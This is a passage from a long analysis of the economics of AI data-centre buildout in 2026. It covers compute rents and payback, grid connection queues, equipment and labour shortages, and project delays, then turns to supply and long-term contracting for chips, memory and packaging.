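These prices can be compared with the payback condition. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, each fully equipped megawatt requires $40 million for computing equipment and $13 million for the building and power connection. Suppose that the equipment earns money for five years, the building and power connection earn money for twenty, and investors require a 12% annual return. Equal yearly payments of $12.8 million would then recover the investment and provide that return. Electricity at an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour adds $0.7 million a year, bringing the yearly total to $13.5 million before staff and repairs.

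A customer who wants capacity for a few months pays about three times that. Some five-year prices are above it and others below. Nscale's average roughly breaks even. Microsoft's contract with IREN falls short, although IREN's costs may be lower than those assumed here and Microsoft paid a fifth in advance. Nvidia pays the highest five-year price, but it has its own reasons to support companies that buy its chips. If the equipment earned money for only three years, as Storm feared, the owner would need about $19 million a year, more than any of the five-year contracts pays.

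The difference has other causes besides expectations. Newer chips earn more per megawatt, and Microsoft's contract dates from before rents rose in the autumn. Owners also accept less for a long commitment because it protects them and reassures their lenders. But the gap is so wide that an owner who could get $40 million for the first year would benefit from accepting $18.5 million a year for five years only if rents in the other four would average about $13 million or less, or if it values certainty highly. Some sellers are more optimistic. Nebius says that it could sell all its 2027 capacity on current terms but is choosing not to, presumably because it expects better ones.

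The pattern makes sense because construction takes so long. Suppose customers want 12 GW today at a price that covers the cost, only 10 GW exists, and builders will bring the total to 20 GW within two years. If demand grows 40% a year, customers will want 23.5 GW by then and the shortage will continue. If it grows 20% a year, they will want 17.3 GW, and about 14% of the capacity will stand idle or rents will fall until someone takes it. The industry is sold out today in both cases, so an investor can't tell from full data centres which one to expect.

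The first premise therefore holds for capacity that was running in the autumn of 2026. Customers paid well above full cost for it, and the weak rents reported in late November had not yet changed that. The premise is much less certain for capacity that opens at the end of the decade. A data centre started in 2027 may not open until 2029, and it would earn most of its revenue in the years for which today's buyers will commit only at prices close to cost.

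## Electric power and construction

Even when customers are waiting for computing capacity, a company can't earn money from its new chips until it has found a site, brought power to it and put up a building. Ambition Capital's *The Race for the Warm Shell* quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, describing his problem as "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". He was short of "warm shells", buildings that already have power and cooling.

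### From land purchase to running chips

In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) of SemiAnalysis, which tracks data centre construction, write that a data centre can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery. Construction alone is usually quicker. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) describes a database of very large sites that Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, compiles from satellite images and permits. Those sites take between just over a year and about 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation.

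Getting power takes much of the remaining time. The developer asks the local utility or grid operator for a connection, and engineers simulate how electricity would flow at peak demand with the new site attached. If a line or substation would overload, the grid needs an upgrade. The developer sees a cost estimate and decides whether to continue. The utility starts work on the upgrades only after a further study settles the physical connection and the two sides sign an agreement.

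Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) explains why connecting to the grid has become so slow. Grid operators take requests in order of arrival and charge almost nothing for them. When a project drops out, its grid upgrades do too, and engineers have to redo any later study that assumed them. One such restudy raised a wind farm's bill from $33.5 million to $99 million when the farm was already running. The median American power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Data centres wait in a separate but similar queue, and Knuhtsen and colleagues report waits of seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas.

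Utilities are also out of practice at meeting rapid growth in demand. American electricity demand grew by about 0.1% a year between 2005 and 2019 and by 1.7% a year between 2020 and 2025, according to *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026). Developers generally request more than 100 MW for a new data centre, and nearly 1 GW for some, while most existing data centres use far less.

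While waiting for a grid connection, the developer can apply for permits, order equipment and start building. The main electrical items are transformers, which change the voltage, and switchgear, which controls and protects the circuits. Most take over a year to arrive, so hyperscalers now order them while still planning the site. Construction typically takes 12 to 18 months, according to Patrizio (2026) in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026 could be delayed*.

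After the roof of a data centre is complete, workers still have to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. Epoch AI assumes that it takes 150 days from the completion of the roof to first operation, or longer if satellite images show no cooling equipment. Nebius' campus in New Jersey had trouble at this stage. Its developer, DataOne, planned to deliver the first 50 MW in four months and 100 MW by the end of 2025. The shell went up very quickly, but some suppliers delivered late, and installing and testing the machinery took much longer than building the shell. By mid-December about 25 MW was running. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the first 50 MW took 10 or 11 months, which is still very fast for the industry.

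Because several steps run in parallel, the slowest sequence sets the opening date. Count in months from the purchase of the land. Let *P* be the wait for permits, *B* the time to build and fit out, *E* the wait for electrical equipment, *F* the time to install and test it, and *G* the wait for power. The site opens after

*T* = max(*P* + *B*, *E* + *F*, *G*)

Suppose a data center needs 12 months for permits, then 18 for construction. Over the same period, its equipment takes 15 months to arrive and another 5 to install, and its grid connection takes 48. The site opens in month 48, and finishing construction six months earlier would not change that. If the developer can run its own generators by month 24, the site opens in month 30, when construction ends. But if one transformer takes 36 months to arrive, installation delays the opening to month 41.

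### Connection queues and capacity auctions

In April 2026 ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of Texas, was assessing requests from large customers for more than 410 GW, nearly five times the state's record demand of about 85 GW. Data centres accounted for over 87% of the total, or roughly 357 GW, up from 143.5 GW six months earlier. Developers' real plans did not grow that fast. Requests are cheap, which encourages developers to apply before they have a customer, or in several places for one project. Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 GW of the Texan requests as phantom. The remaining 99 GW would still more than double the state's peak demand.

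Texas now requires developers to prove they control the site, pay a study fee of at least $100,000 and accept cuts in supply, and speculative filings have slowed. The length of a connection queue is poor evidence of how much computing capacity the grid is holding back, because the queue includes speculative projects. Waiting time is better evidence, since serious projects are delayed while the speculative ones ahead of them are studied.

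Auction prices are more informative because somebody has to pay them. PJM, the largest American grid operator, serves an area between Chicago, New Jersey and North Carolina. It holds auctions in which power plant owners sell commitments to be available when demand is high. Electricity suppliers paid $14.7 billion in 2025, up from $2.2 billion the year before, and PJM still could not buy enough to meet projected demand. Markets behave this way when supply can hardly respond. Yet many gigawatts of renewable projects had been waiting in PJM's connection queue for five years or more. Works in Progress reports that connecting 30% of them would have cut the auction's cost by 63%, which suggests that PJM lacks grid connections more than it lacks people willing to build power plants.

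Part of the price of electricity may reflect mistaken forecasts. Wholesale electricity prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states rose 76% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, notes that some observers blame the regional operator's forecasts instead. Texas, where prices depend less on forecasts, has also added many data centres, but its prices have risen much less.

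The grids are also connecting a good deal of new demand. According to forecasts reported by S&P Global (2026), data centres' use of utility power will rise this year by 27.7% in Virginia, to 16.6 GW, and by 35.9% in Texas, to 13.5 GW. Together, the increases total about 7 GW.

### Turbines, transformers and workers

Builders who want new power plants, whether their own or a utility's, face a queue for gas turbines. GE Vernova, an American manufacturer, had a turbine backlog of 116 GW in July 2026 and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Data centres are only some of its customers. The whole company's orders rose by 96% to $29.3 billion in the third quarter, according to a German news brief (*GE Vernova*, 2026).

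Transformers are also delayed, sometimes by a single component. Makers of large transformers depend on Reinhausen bushings for the device that adjusts the voltage. Suppliers quote three to five years for these bushings, which delays the rest of the high-voltage equipment. More factories will help eventually, but Hitachi Energy announced a new plant at South Boston in September 2025 and does not expect to run it until 2028.

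Buyers can get power equipment sooner by paying in advance to hold a slot in the queue. For on-site power systems, paying 10% to 15% of the price upfront is now standard. Richer builders therefore get their turbines ahead of poorer ones, but the factory makes the same number. Some of the extra money becomes profit for suppliers. Vertiv and Schneider, which make electrical equipment for data centres, now earn margins above 20%. More finance increases total supply only after manufacturers expand, which takes two to three years.

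Labour could become the tightest shortage, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, because electricians cannot be mass-produced. Over 5,000 people work on the 1.2 GW campus at Abilene, Texas, part of OpenAI's Stargate project. At that rate, 100 GW would need about 417,000 workers. By comparison, the United States has 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers.

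But that comparison assumes all 100 GW would be under construction at once. Van Nieuwerburgh cites an estimate from the National Laboratory of the Rockies that 36 GW of American data centres were under construction in early 2026, on top of about 50 GW installed. At Abilene's number of workers per gigawatt, those sites would employ 150,000 people, about 2% of the country's construction workers. The national total looks manageable, though builders may still struggle to find enough people in particular trades at remote sites. In Abilene, hyperscalers pay inflated wages and house workers on site. They are also starting to use prefabricated sections, which move much of the skilled work into factories.

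### How many projects are late

The best-known estimate, from the energy data company Sightline Climate (2026), is that 30% to 50% of the data center capacity due in 2026 will not open that year. Sightline tracks 777 sites of more than 50 MW announced since 2024, totaling 190 GW. Roughly 140 projects, totaling at least 16 GW, were scheduled to open in 2026. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed this year* (2026) reports that only 5 GW of that was under construction and that a quarter of the projects had not disclosed a power source. In July, Patrizio reported identical numbers from a firm called Currence, which suggests that both sets come from the same count, by then about five months old.

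Sightline forecast fewer delays than its construction count implies. If construction takes at least a year, sites where work hadn't started by February can't open by December, so 11 of the 16 GW, or 69%, should be late. The lower forecast makes sense if Sightline suspected it had missed some construction.

Sightline found that about 5 GW of the 12 GW of data center capacity due in the United States in 2026 was under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues think the true figure is higher. They count more than 5 GW at the two largest hyperscalers, not including the sites that other developers are building. They also argue that many of the projects not yet under construction were never going to open in 2026. For example, the developer of the proposed 5 GW Data City campus promised 300 MW for this year, but satellite images show no work on the site.

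SemiAnalysis sells a rival tracker, so it has an interest in this dispute. Over six months, its forecast of what hyperscalers would build for themselves by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1%, and its forecast for leased buildings changed by less than 5%. That is good evidence against a sudden collapse in construction, but it doesn't show that developers keep their promises, because SemiAnalysis had already moved the doubtful projects to 2028 or later.

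The record for 2025 is more reliable than either forecast. Of 110 projects due that year, 26% were late, and Patrizio reports that another 10% quietly postponed their opening dates. SynMax, another vendor of tracking data, found in *Data center construction trends 2025–2027* that the median time to come online fell by five months in 2025. Both findings can be true if developers are building faster but promising more than they can build.

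Delays on this scale have not stopped growth. The record capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. But planned capacity still far exceeds what is running. Stargate had 0.3 GW running in the United States in April 2026, and Epoch AI projects more than 9 GW there by 2029.

### Cancellations, local opposition and the elections

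Few of the projects that Sightline tracks are cancelled outright. Its database listed nine cancelled projects in February, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). That count probably misses many others, since developers often withdraw a proposal before a public vote and try again in a friendlier county. Counting rejected proposals instead would overstate cancellations, because it would include projects that moved elsewhere.

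Counts of moratoriums, which freeze new building permits, can also be a poor guide to how much construction is blocked. Sightline found more than ten new proposals in American states in a single month. By April at least 12 states had moratorium bills, and at least four Indiana counties had enacted a freeze, though none of the four had any data centres. Maine's governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban, but developers had planned less than 5 MW of data-centre capacity there.

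Opposition does more damage when a large project also needs difficult permits. Oracle and the developer STACK planned a Stargate campus in New Mexico with its own two gas-fired power systems. Each system's application listed nitrogen oxide emissions just below 250 tons a year, the threshold for stricter rules. State officials calculated that the systems could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. They received about 7,155 public comments, ordered a hearing and postponed the decision by three months. In April Oracle dropped the turbines from its plans and applied to use fuel cells, which generate electricity from gas without burning it and would emit about 37 tons.

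Oracle could afford the cleaner fuel cells, but they still needed gas, and the only pipeline that would supply it had not been built. Oracle could not buy a right of way for the pipeline. New Mexico refused to let it cross state land, and a federal regulator then opened a full review of the route. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power there before 2029.

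According to Compute Forecast's *US Midterms 2026, Part 1* (2026), much of the political risk to data centres after the November 2026 congressional elections lies with state governments, utility commissions and local communities rather than Washington. Voters had come to see data centres as a cause of expensive electricity. The trade site estimates that 46 to 70 GW of planned capacity in seven states could be delayed beyond 2030 or cancelled, more than half of it in Texas.

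This is a forecast of decisions that officials have not yet made. Phantom projects are also most common in Texas, so some of the threatened capacity may never have had a customer. Compute Forecast gives a much lower risk for projects already under construction. If it is right, the elections will have little effect on the supply of computing capacity in 2027 but may affect it substantially around 2030.

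### What electricity costs and what waiting costs

A constant load of one gigawatt uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year. Doubling the price from $60 to $120 per megawatt-hour (MWh) raises the annual cost from $0.53 billion to $1.05 billion.

Depreciation is far larger than the power bill. Van Nieuwerburgh's campus costs $41 billion per GW, of which $28 billion is for computing equipment. Spreading the equipment cost evenly over five years and the other $13 billion over twenty gives depreciation of $6.25 billion a year, including $5.6 billion for the equipment. Doubling the price of electricity would add about 8% to the $6.25 billion. Electricity would have to cost about $710 per MWh for the power bill to match depreciation. If the whole gigawatt were equipped instead of 70% of it, depreciation would rise to $8.65 billion a year, and doubling the price of electricity would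 add only 6%.

Equipment that sits idle for a year without power therefore loses $5.6 billion of its value. Paying $120 instead of $60 for power throughout the equipment's five-year life would cost an extra $2.6 billion, so the builder loses less by buying expensive power immediately than by waiting a year for cheap power. Waiting also ties up $41 billion of investors' money for a year, which costs another $4.9 billion at a required return of 12%.

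Keeping equipment in storage for a year may cost less than a fifth of its value if old chips stay as scarce as they were in 2026. A builder can also avoid most of the loss by sending the chips to another site or ordering them later. Both are harder when it has to book chips and power years ahead and one of them is delayed.

Gui and Dai (2026), in *Power Couple?*, reach a similar conclusion from theory. In their model, a developer chooses its AI's capability, *x*, on a scale from 0 to 1, which requires energy of *kx*^(1+*α*), where *k* is the energy per unit of computing and *α* measures how steeply the need rises. If the market value of capability grows at least as fast as the energy required, the developer chooses the most capable model, even when the extra electricity comes from fossil fuels. If value grows more slowly, energy costs limit the capability it chooses. They think the first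 case may describe today's frontier. They also write that the AI boom has made electricity a "binding constraint" on innovation, but this is a different claim, because the developer in their model can always buy more power at some price, while Nadella apparently could not get enough to plug in all his chips.

### Ways around the grid

On-site gas has delivered the most striking results. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened a data centre in Memphis in 2024 when the grid could reportedly supply only 8 MW. It installed 422 MW of gas turbines and planned to keep them as a backup once the utility upgraded the connection. Ostrovsky writes that xAI brought 140 MW of data centre online in 122 days. The turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls, and researchers at the University of Tennessee found that nitrogen dioxide spiked in nearby neighbourhoods. Other developers may find it harder to get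 permission to do the same.

Data centers that plan to generate some or all of their own power make up fewer than 10% of announced projects but nearly half of the 190 GW of announced capacity, according to Patrizio. That share is just under 95 GW, which is not far below GE Vernova's turbine backlog for all customers. SemiAnalysis' *US Grid Constraints* forecasts that the United States will add less than 10 GW of gas-fired capacity a year in 2026 and 2027, and more from 2028. Fuel cells and smaller engines can fill some of the gap, but they also need gas, and pipelines can take a long time to build, as at Oracle's campus in New Mexico.

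Battery capacity on the grid has grown quickly. Texas had almost none in 2020 and 8.6 GW by October 2025. Oracle has a deal with DTE, a utility, for batteries to support one of its sites. Batteries can carry a data centre through an evening peak, but they run down after a few hours and need another source of power to recharge, so they can't run a site all day on their own. They make a limited grid connection more useful but don't replace it.

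Flexible load could, in theory, provide far more power than either. Grid operators size their lines and power plants for a few hours of extreme demand, and in Texas 42% of capacity stood unused for half of 2024. If data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25% by partly shutting down at peak times, the American grid could recover 76 GW of spare capacity, according to Ostrovsky. That cut equals about 22 hours a year at full power. At Nscale's average charge of $13.45 million per MW, it would cost the owner about $34 million a year per GW in lost rent. Leaving the equipment idle for a year would cost the same owner $5.6 billion.

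AI training suits this arrangement, because developers can save a partly trained model and resume later, as Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap* points out. Answering users' requests is harder to interrupt. Hyperdimensional's *Out of Thin Air* recommends flexible load because transmission lines, transformers and turbines will stay scarce for several years.

So far the idea has mostly produced proposals rather than usable capacity. Ostrovsky says data centres would already be doing it if it were easy, and SemiAnalysis expects on-site power to prevail. The spare power between peaks is also limited. Each new data centre that runs around the clock uses some of it, so the next one has to shut down more often.

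Power plants have an equivalent arrangement. Texas connects them before it finishes grid upgrades if they agree to switch off when lines are full. This is a large part of why its queue moves faster than others. Developers elsewhere can choose the same terms, but 87% of requested capacity takes the slower route of waiting for upgrades. A plant that can't guarantee its output loses the payments that grids outside Texas make to plants for being available at peak demand.

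### China and Europe

American AI companies warn that a lack of energy could make the United States lose its lead over China. For now, China seems to be short of advanced chips. Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been a problem for his company, but that bans on advanced chips were. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* quotes him and puts the American advantage in computing capacity at about tenfold. If chips limit what Chinese labs can run, extra power plants would add little to the labs' output, however cheaply China can build them.

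China's manufacturers seem able to supply the equipment that American builders are waiting for. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that Chinese companies are quietly relieving shortages of high-end electrical equipment in the United States, and that xAI probably uses transformers or circuit breakers from the Chinese maker Sieyuan. China has also long used prefabricated data centres, which Americans are just beginning to adopt. With unlimited chips, China might therefore build faster than the United States, but the export controls have kept this from being tested.

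Europe's position is closer to America's. Independent companies build most power plants and depend on the local grid for a connection. Connections are so scarce that businesses sell or lease land mainly because it has one. These deals, which are also common in crowded American cities, are a sign of a high shadow price, since the buyer pays to skip the wait. They help the buyer open sooner, but they don't increase the total power in use unless the seller had left the connection unused.

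### Whether money can buy a way past the limit

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that electricity limits American computing capacity more acutely than anything else. Works in Progress agrees that power is the main bottleneck, but attributes it to the process of connecting to the grid rather than a shortage of energy. Nadella's idle chips support both views, as does xAI's data centre in Memphis, which could run at scale as soon as it had its own turbines. Output rose when power became available, as one would expect if power were a binding constraint.

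On the other side, Ostrovsky argues that a company willing to pay for the chips can probably pay for the power too, and that supply will rise with demand. American generation hardly grew for two decades because demand hardly grew, so the stagnation is weak evidence that utilities can't build. The cost calculation strongly supports this view. AI companies can outbid almost any other user of electricity and have many ways to spend the money. Meta, for instance, is paying the utility Entergy to build and run a power plant for it.

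Much of the disagreement is about timing and whether the question concerns one company or the whole industry. xAI could buy turbines because most of its rivals were still waiting for grid connections. When developers plan about 95 GW of on-site power, they compete for the same turbines, and paying in advance mainly determines who gets them first. But grid connections that utilities leave idle between peaks and equipment from Chinese factories can add capacity sooner. Regulation, engineering and politics limit these options more than money does.

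Power and construction limit how much data center capacity can open in 2026 and 2027, and new finance can do little to change that in time. Money should matter more from about 2028, as new transformer factories and gas plants open. Manufacturers will expand production further only if they expect data center builders to keep buying, but those builders' customers will commit to five years at most.

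## Chips, memory and packaging

Chip makers, like makers of electrical transformers, must commit to new factories years before they know how much customers will buy. Making a chip also involves more companies than making a transformer, and a shortage at one of them can delay all the others.

### How an AI chip is made

An AI processor, or accelerator, starts as part of a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. Foundries such as TSMC make chips to other companies' designs. Their lithography machines project the circuit pattern onto the wafer one layer at a time, and other machines etch and fill it, a process that takes months. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

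The processor needs data much faster than ordinary memory can deliver it. Memory makers therefore stack thin chips of DRAM, the working memory in every computer, and connect them with thousands of vertical wires. This is called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. According to *AI infrastructure supply and demand*, a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of standard DRAM. Shifting wafers to HBM therefore reduces the supply of standard DRAM for phones and PCs, which is why they have become more expensive too.

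Advanced packaging joins the processor to its memory. TSMC places the processor and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) side by side on a layer of very fine wiring, then mounts the whole on a substrate, a small board that connects it to the rest of the computer. TSMC now mass-produces packages five times the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, and is developing versions nine and fourteen times that area, according to 张雅琦 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of the company's October results call. Firms such as Dell and Supermicro then assemble the packaged chips into servers and racks, with network chips and optical links.

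Almost every step in adding capacity is slow. In October TSMC announced an additional factory at Tainan for its 3-nanometre process, one of its most advanced, and expects volume production in the first half of 2028. The building for its second Arizona factory is finished, but crews are still installing the machines, and production will start in the third quarter of 2027. The machines now take 12 to 24 months to arrive, up from about six before the boom. ASML plans to make about 30% more EUV machines in 2027, and no foundry can expand its most advanced production faster than ASML supplies them.

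### Where supply was tightest in late 2026

The worst shortage was in memory. All six memory and storage companies covered in *AI infrastructure supply and demand* had sold out, and no new HBM capacity was due before 2027. DRAM contract prices rose by 93% to 98% in the first quarter of 2026 and by another 58% to 63% in the second, roughly tripling in half a year. Micron raised its prices by about 60% in a single quarter and shipped only a few per cent more.

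Extra spending on memory therefore bought very little extra memory, at least at first. Amazon raised its planned capital spending for 2026 from about $200 billion to about $220 billion, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, attributed the increase to the cost of memory. If he is right, Amazon will spend up to $20 billion more for about the same computing capacity.

Memory makers expect the shortage to last. SK hynix's chief executive predicted that 2027 would bring the worst shortage in the industry's history, and Micron's said he could not see when supply would catch up. Both have a reason to say so, since customers who fear a shortage sign longer contracts. The rise in prices is stronger evidence of a shortage than these forecasts.

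Processors are also in short supply. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in October that the gap between wafer supply and demand was still large and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC was adding capacity. 郑栩彤 (2026) also reports in *台积电季度净利润创新高* that TSMC expects to double its output of 2-nanometre chips in 2027. The company has nearly 20 factories under construction worldwide.

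The packaging shortage is easing. In July Wei said that supply was tight enough to limit his customers' growth, but *AI infrastructure supply and demand* forecasts that the shortfall will shrink from about 20% earlier in 2026 to 10% by the end of the year, and stop limiting output during 2027. Shortages of smaller components could still cause problems. Intel and Broadcom are short of substrates, and Broadcom hopes that a plant in Singapore will help in its 2027 financial year. Coherent, which makes lasers for optical links, cannot get enough production capacity for indium phosphide, a material the lasers need.

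The wait for finished systems depends on the seller. *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) cites one reseller who said that ordinary companies might wait 8 to 12 months. Another said that Supermicro could deliver certain models in about two weeks, when rivals quoted 12 to 16 weeks, because Supermicro had bought stock before it had customers for it.

### Nvidia's $100 billion shortfall

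Nvidia's supply could fall roughly $100 billion short of what its customers need in 2027. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (August 2026), Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, said customers' forecasts implied that revenue would double in the next financial year, which is roughly calendar 2027, but that supply would allow growth of only about 70%. Martin calculated that the missing 30 percentage points were worth about $123 billion, based on the $411 billion of revenue that analysts expected in the current year.

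The gap has probably narrowed a little. EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026) reports that by 1 December Kress expected growth of about 75%. Nvidia had by then reported $115.8 billion for its third quarter. Adding the two earlier quarters and its forecast of $130 billion for the fourth gives $424 billion for the year. If customers still wanted twice as much as this year, the gap would be 25% of this year's revenue, or $106 billion, but they may have raised their forecasts too.

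Some of that demand may be duplicate requests, and the dollar figures also exaggerate the physical gap. Nvidia puts its potential revenue per gigawatt at $25 billion for its Blackwell systems and $40 billion for their successor, Vera Rubin. At $40 billion per gigawatt, $106 billion would equip about 2.7 GW. In the extreme case that Nvidia sold only Blackwell this year and only Vera Rubin next year, its revenue could grow by 70% while the gigawatts equipped grew by only 6%. Computing capacity would still grow much faster than 6%, because Vera Rubin does far more work with the same power.

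### Why suppliers build less than buyers want

Suppose a supplier has to choose its capacity before it knows how much customers will want. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who has to order the day's copies in the morning. If the supplier builds one unit too few, it loses the margin *m* that the unit would have earned. If it builds one too many, it bears the cost *c* of an idle unit. Let *F*(*Q*) be the probability that demand is no greater than capacity *Q*, so that everyone who wants a unit gets one. The last unit sells with probability 1 − *F*(*Q*) and stands idle with probability *F*(*Q*). It is worth building as long as (1 − *F*(*Q*))*m* is greater than *F*(*Q*)*c*, so the supplier stops where

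*F*(*Q*) = *m*/(*m* + *c*)

If a supplier earns 50 on each unit of capacity it sells and loses 50 on each unit that sits idle, it maximizes its own expected profit by building to the median demand forecast, even though it will then run short half the time.

The supplier's buyers also lose money when a unit is missing, because a cloud provider without memory can't use the processor, rack or powered building it has already paid for. If the supplier loses 50 on each missing unit and its buyers lose 100, their combined loss is 150, and the best capacity for all of them together is where *F*(*Q*) = 150/(150 + 50), the 75th percentile.

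If demand follows a bell curve with an average of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20, the supplier builds 100, but about 113 would be best for the supplier and buyers combined. Building the extra 13 would gain the buyers about 500 on average and cost the supplier about 175. The buyers could pay the supplier any amount between the two, and everyone would be better off. Without such a payment, the supplier doesn't build the extra units, even though nobody has made a mistake and no lender has refused a loan.

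When a component is in short supply, the gap between the buyer's loss and the supplier's should be widest if the component is cheap compared with the product it delays. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75% of sales. If a missing memory stack stops it from selling an accelerator, it loses that margin on the whole accelerator, while the memory maker loses only its profit on the stack.

But memory makers now earn very high margins, which should make them more willing to build. Micron's operating margin reached 80.7% and SK hynix's 80%, according to EconoTimes' *Micron, SK hynix Report Record Results as AI Memory Supply Remains Constrained* (2026). On a price of 100, that is a margin of about 80 and costs of about 20. If they lost the whole 20 on an idle unit, under the rule they would build to the 80th percentile, which is past the joint optimum in the example.

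The makers have two reasons for caution. First, the margin that matters is the one when the factory opens, perhaps in 2028, and if the price had halved by then, the same calculation would give only the 60th percentile. Second, the rule assumes a fixed price, but with only three large makers, an extra factory lowers the price of everything they sell. A company that sells 100 units at 100 each, with costs of 20 per unit, earns 8,000. If it adds ten units and the price falls to 85, it sells all 110 but earns only 7,150. Buyers gain from the lower price, so this second reason for caution protects the makers' profits without saving society anything.

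### How deposits and long contracts close the gap

Buyers can change the supplier's choice by taking on part of the risk. In the example, if they covered two-thirds of the cost of any idle unit, the supplier's own idle cost would fall from 50 to about 17, and it would choose the 75th percentile. Buyers would want a lower price in return, because otherwise the supplier would keep the whole gain. Hyperscalers seem to have made this kind of bargain, since their memory contracts limit how far prices can rise.

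Deposits and long commitments spread quickly through the industry in 2026.

| Company | Arrangement | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Micron | Deposits and commitments from its customers | $22 billion |
| SanDisk | Contracts with eight customers, with a minimum price | at least $93.9 billion |
| Marvell | Deposits it paid to reserve wafers and substrates | $0.87 billion |
| AMD | Binding purchase commitments | $30.3 billion, up from $9.4 billion |
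| Broadcom | Binding purchase commitments | $128.1 billion, up from $0.1 billion |

According to *AI infrastructure supply and demand*, SanDisk, which makes flash memory for storage, has sold more than four times its latest annual revenue in advance. The contracts set a minimum price, which matters as much as the volume because without it a customer could honour the contract in a glut and still pay almost nothing. SanDisk's total assumes that every sale is at that minimum, so it is the least the company should receive if its customers pay.

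Nvidia's commitments are the largest. They rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter, mainly for memory, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that they had reached $390 billion by late October.

Micron keeps four-fifths of its revenue as operating profit, so it can finance a factory itself or borrow the money easily, and it hardly needs customers' deposits for that purpose. The deposits help because they provide what memory makers lack, which is a credible commitment to future demand. A customer who stands to lose a deposit is less likely to place the same order with two other suppliers.

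Nvidia's supply agreements are short compared with the life of a factory. Of the $279 billion in its July schedule, $267 billion falls due by January 2029 and only $12 billion later. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports Kress's statement that the agreements run to the end of the decade, which is true of some. A memory plant that opened in mid-2028 would have about half a year of sales under the July schedule and then depend on new orders. Nvidia may have bought supply for later years since July. Western Digital, which makes hard drives, was already negotiating contracts for 2029 to 2031.

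As with gas turbines, a prepayment at first mostly determines who gets the existing supply. When Nvidia reserves memory that a maker has already planned to produce, a smaller buyer goes without. Nvidia attributed weak sales of consumer PCs partly to the price of memory. Martin similarly argues that Nvidia's financial support for its customers turns more demand into orders and so adds to the shortage. Total output grows only later, if the contracts lead somebody to build more capacity.

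There are signs that the contracts are leading suppliers to expand. Applied Materials, which makes chip-making machines, now receives deposits and has discussed orders as far ahead as 2030, and its sales of memory equipment rose 52% from a year earlier. SK hynix has raised $26.5 billion for new capacity. TSMC will spend $60 billion to $64 billion this year, and analysts' average forecast for 2027 is about $75 billion. It's hard to say how much of this the contracts caused, because prices that triple in six months would also encourage suppliers to expand.

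Customers can also share the investment. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought shares in ASML and helped pay for its research, partly to get EUV machines sooner. TSMC is now discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, a chip factory that Tesla and SpaceX are planning. Wei insisted that TSMC would have to run the factory. Under such a deal, Tesla and SpaceX would bear much of the risk of the factory sitting idle, and TSMC would provide the expertise. But a deal is some way off, and the factory is further off still.

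### The case for caution

Memory makers have seen shortages turn into gluts before. After a shortage during the pandemic, demand for PCs and phones fell in 2022 just as new capacity was arriving. Micron's revenue fell from $30.8 billion in its 2022 financial year to $15.5 billion in 2023, when it lost $5.8 billion. During earlier gluts, the German memory maker Qimonda became insolvent in 2009, and Elpida, the last large Japanese one, went bankrupt in 2012. Three companies now dominate the industry, partly because competitors like these failed.

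Memory prices are unusually prone to collapse when makers overbuild. A factory costs so much to build and so little to keep running that its owner keeps producing even at terrible prices, and one company's DRAM is close to a substitute for another's. The makers also all see the same high prices and order machines at about the same time. Suppose each surplus unit costs its maker 150, including the revenue lost to lower prices on everything else it sells. If its margin is 50 per unit, under the newsvendor rule the maker should build only to the 25th percentile of forecast demand, since 50/(50 + 150) = 0.25.

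This is a good defence of the makers' business judgement but a weaker one of the outcome, because most of the 150 is money buyers would save, and the joint optimum in the example is still the 75th percentile. The bankruptcies caused losses, but the factories often kept running under new owners, as Elpida's did under Micron.

Suppliers have a better reason to be cautious when the forecasts themselves are wrong. A supplier that knows its customers double their orders in a shortage should ignore part of what they ask for. Customers can convince it to build more by accepting contracts that cost them money if their forecasts are wrong. Many did so in 2026, mostly for two or three years.

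### Chips or sites

In September, Hock Tan said Broadcom could ship "significantly more" chips, but that customers might not deploy them on time. His remark is the best-known evidence that chips are no longer the limit.

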